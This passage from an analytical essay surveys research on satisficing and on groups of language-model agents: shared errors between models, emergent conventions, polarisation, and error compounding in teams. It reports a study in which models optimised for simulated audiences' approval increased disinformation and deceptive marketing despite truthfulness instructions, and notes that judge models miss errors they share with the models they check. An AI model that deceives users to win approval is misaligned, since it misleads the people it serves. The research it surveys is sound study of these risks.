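These theorems concern stability and don't establish whether the stable outcome is moderate or good. In one of Pradelski and Tarbush's examples, two brothers each write down a number from one to ten. If the numbers differ, the brother with the lower number receives it plus twelve, and the other receives his own number. If they match, each receives double his number. At 10 and 10, each brother receives 20, but either could get 21 by switching to 9. No pair of numbers is stable if both brothers insist on their best response. If each accepts his second-best response, 10 and 10 is the only equilibrium, and it also gives the brothers the highest possible total.

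Satisficing does not guarantee such a good result. Raising k adds equilibria but never removes any, so every bad Nash equilibrium remains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither confesses than if both do. Two satisficers can both stay silent or both confess. Satisficing can therefore improve the best equilibrium in a game but not the worst one.

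Markets offer another test, since prices combine the choices of many investors. In *Investments and Asset Pricing in a World of Satisficing Agents*, Berrada, Bossaerts and Ugazio (2024) use a method from control engineering to model an investor who picks the portfolio whose returns would be least surprising compared with a desired pattern. This investor mostly behaves as if optimising, but may accept risk without any extra expected return. Asset prices can then differ substantially from those predicted by standard theory.

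This gives little support to the idea that markets make satisficers safe. If many investors ignored risk premiums in this way, buyers might no longer be able to tell from a risky asset's price how dangerous it is.

### Shared errors between language models

Averaging and voting work best when agents make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. For 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

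Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. They may therefore gain less from checking one another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge often overrated less accurate models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants, a relative cut-off like a quantilizer's. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same ranking, 75% would get none.

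Part of this gap is reasonable, since firms with good judgement should often agree about weak applicants. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a similar problem for measuring shared errors. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Each model is right 70% of the time overall, so if their results were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of questions. The actual figure would be 66%, even if the models' results were related only through the difficulty of the questions.

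Difficulty alone does not easily explain why models choose the same wrong answer, although one wrong answer may seem more plausible than the others. For safety, the cause matters less than the result, because if every model gets a hard case wrong, a vote among them will also get it wrong.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, half the variance of each agent's error comes from a source that all the agents share. Five agents that decide by their average estimate then approve the harmful plan 9.8% of the time instead of 1.3%, and adding agents can never bring this below 7.9%. But if any one agent can act alone, shared errors lower the risk from 58% to 41%, because the agents tend to be wrong at the same time.

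Developers and their customers may still have reasons to share a model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user while leaving everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites the same work on the extreme case, in which many institutions use one model and their errors become perfectly correlated.

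### Conventions that nobody chose

Agents that start with independent views may lose them by interacting. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 otherwise. They remembered only their last five rounds, and nobody told them they belonged to a group. Every group came to use a single letter.

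The agents behaved much like the satisficing parties of Bendor and colleagues, which keep a winning platform and change a losing one. In a simpler game with two letters, Q and M, agents kept their letter after 99.4% of first-round matches and switched after 97.3% of first-round failures. But an electorate chose between the parties' platforms, whereas the winning letter depended only on the agents' interactions with each other.

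Groups could develop a preference even when their agents started without one. In the two-letter game, one model initially chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By the third round, it chose M 56.3% of the time, and further interactions reinforced the preference.

Such a bias persists in larger groups and can grow stronger. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated larger populations using choice probabilities taken from four models. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o populations that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the populations grew. Beyond a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. When the choice was between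 "her" and "his", populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two on "his", although individual agents had nearly the same preferences in all four.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents must always use another word to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group. The 2% figure came from a population of 48, so one such agent was enough.

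These experiments make agreement likely because their scoring rewards matching. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points this out, and researchers already knew that such rewards produce conventions. Critics have also argued that the models may just be reproducing what they learned about such games in training. The experimenters answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that unbiased agents still produced biased groups, and that small minorities could overturn conventions. Tests of single agents did not reveal the bias, which matters more to a developer than where the bias came from.

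### Groups that leave the centre

Other experiments deal with political opinions, where the centre has a clear meaning. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 agents opinions that roughly followed a bell curve, with 40% neutral. The agents chose whom to talk to, tried to persuade one another and updated their views. The neutral share fell to 22.5% on party alignment, 5.1% on an abortion ban and 0.4% on gun control.

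At first, more agents ended up on the left than on the right. Right-leaning agents were more likely to write messages or update their opinions in ways that contradicted their stated position. When Piao and colleagues had the agents check for such contradictions, the two camps became balanced. The average opinion was then moderate even though most agents were not, much like the two parties that settle on either side of the centre.

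Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, often found that groups moved to one side instead of producing a moderate total. They ran groups of 25 agents on small open models through ten rounds of discussion on four contested topics. Each group started with positions balanced for and against. They compared each group with the same agents working alone, when each agent could read only its own earlier replies.

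The lone agents lost 44% of the variance in their opinions on average, so some of the loss did not come from discussion. But the groups ended with less variety than the lone agents in 98 of 108 runs, and their views were more extreme. In 53 runs, all the agents that still took a position ended up on the same side. Three ways of prompting agents to keep their own views mostly delayed the collapse by about a round.

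The results may differ because Piao and colleagues let agents choose their contacts, so like-minded agents could cluster, whereas Fadel and colleagues used fixed networks. The agents' design matters too. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a polarisation score fell from 2.99 to 2.64 with a simpler memory, and to 2.61 with a different model. There is no reason to expect every population of AI agents to show the same pattern.

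*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) notes that agents in older mathematical models of opinion reach consensus or split into groups depending on how much disagreement they tolerate. This resembles the critical tolerance in the party model, but there the voters keep their opinions and only the parties move. Nobody has a written rule for how a language model changes its opinion, so nobody can calculate a critical tolerance for it. Even when agents agree, as in many of Fadel and colleagues' runs, they may agree on an extreme.

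### Teams that divide the work

When each agent in a team does one part of a larger task, a single uncorrected error can spoil the whole task. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if errors are independent and nobody checks them, a team of n agents is at most n times as likely to fail as one agent. With ten agents and a 1% chance of error each, the team fails 9.6% of the time. A coordinator that catches three errors in four would reduce this to about 2.5%.

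The paper cites measurements from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), in which independent teams multiplied errors by 17.2 and teams with a central coordinator multiplied them by 4.4. By a different measure in the same study, coordinated teams made 22.7% fewer errors on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Checking seems to help, although a checker with the same blind spots as the workers won't catch the errors those blind spots cause.

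### An AI in the party's place

The AI agents in all these groups are like voters, because their choices are the ones that combine. But an AI system that seeks people's approval is more like a party. Developers often train language models on people's ratings, and a person who rates an answer as good enough resembles a voter who finds a party satisfactory. The training process still maximises those ratings, even though the people giving them satisfice.

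Parties in the voter models move towards the centre because each has only one position to offer everyone, and moving closer to some voters means moving away from others. A chatbot can answer each user separately, so it does not face this trade-off. It can agree with a left-wing user in one conversation and a right-wing user in the next, and satisfy both completely. It would be pulled towards the centre only if it had to give everybody the same answer.

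The parties in those models also cannot misrepresent themselves. A party 0.9 away from a voter with a tolerance of 0.5 has a 20% chance of satisfying that voter. If it could convince the voter that it was only 0.5 away, the chance would rise to 61% without the party changing its position.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models learn to win over simulated audiences. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These behaviours increased even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

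Real audiences may be harder to fool than simulated ones, or may punish dishonesty later. But the experiment shows that competition for approval can reward something other than a moderate position. Voters in the mathematical models judge where each party stands, while the simulated audiences judged what the language models wrote.

### Competition between agents

Competition may also change which agents people use. Suppose 99% of the agents in use satisfice and 1% optimise harder for customer approval. If the ratio of harder optimisers to satisficers grows by 10% each month, the harder optimisers will make up half the total after about four years, even if every satisficer works as designed.

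Customers can create optimisation pressure even if every agent satisfices. Suppose 100 developers each release an agent, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of using a harmful method that also earns it the highest approval scores. If customers all choose the agent with the best score, they pick a harmful one 63% of the time. This is in effect best-of-100 sampling on the developers' products. The agents' individual thresholds don't prevent this, because a single harmful agent among the 100 would get the best score.

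In Bendor and colleagues' model, the same kind of selection made policy moderate because voters compared the parties' platforms accurately. If customers could compare the actual effects of AI agents as accurately, competition would favour the safer ones. But if a harmful method raises approval scores, customers probably cannot see it.
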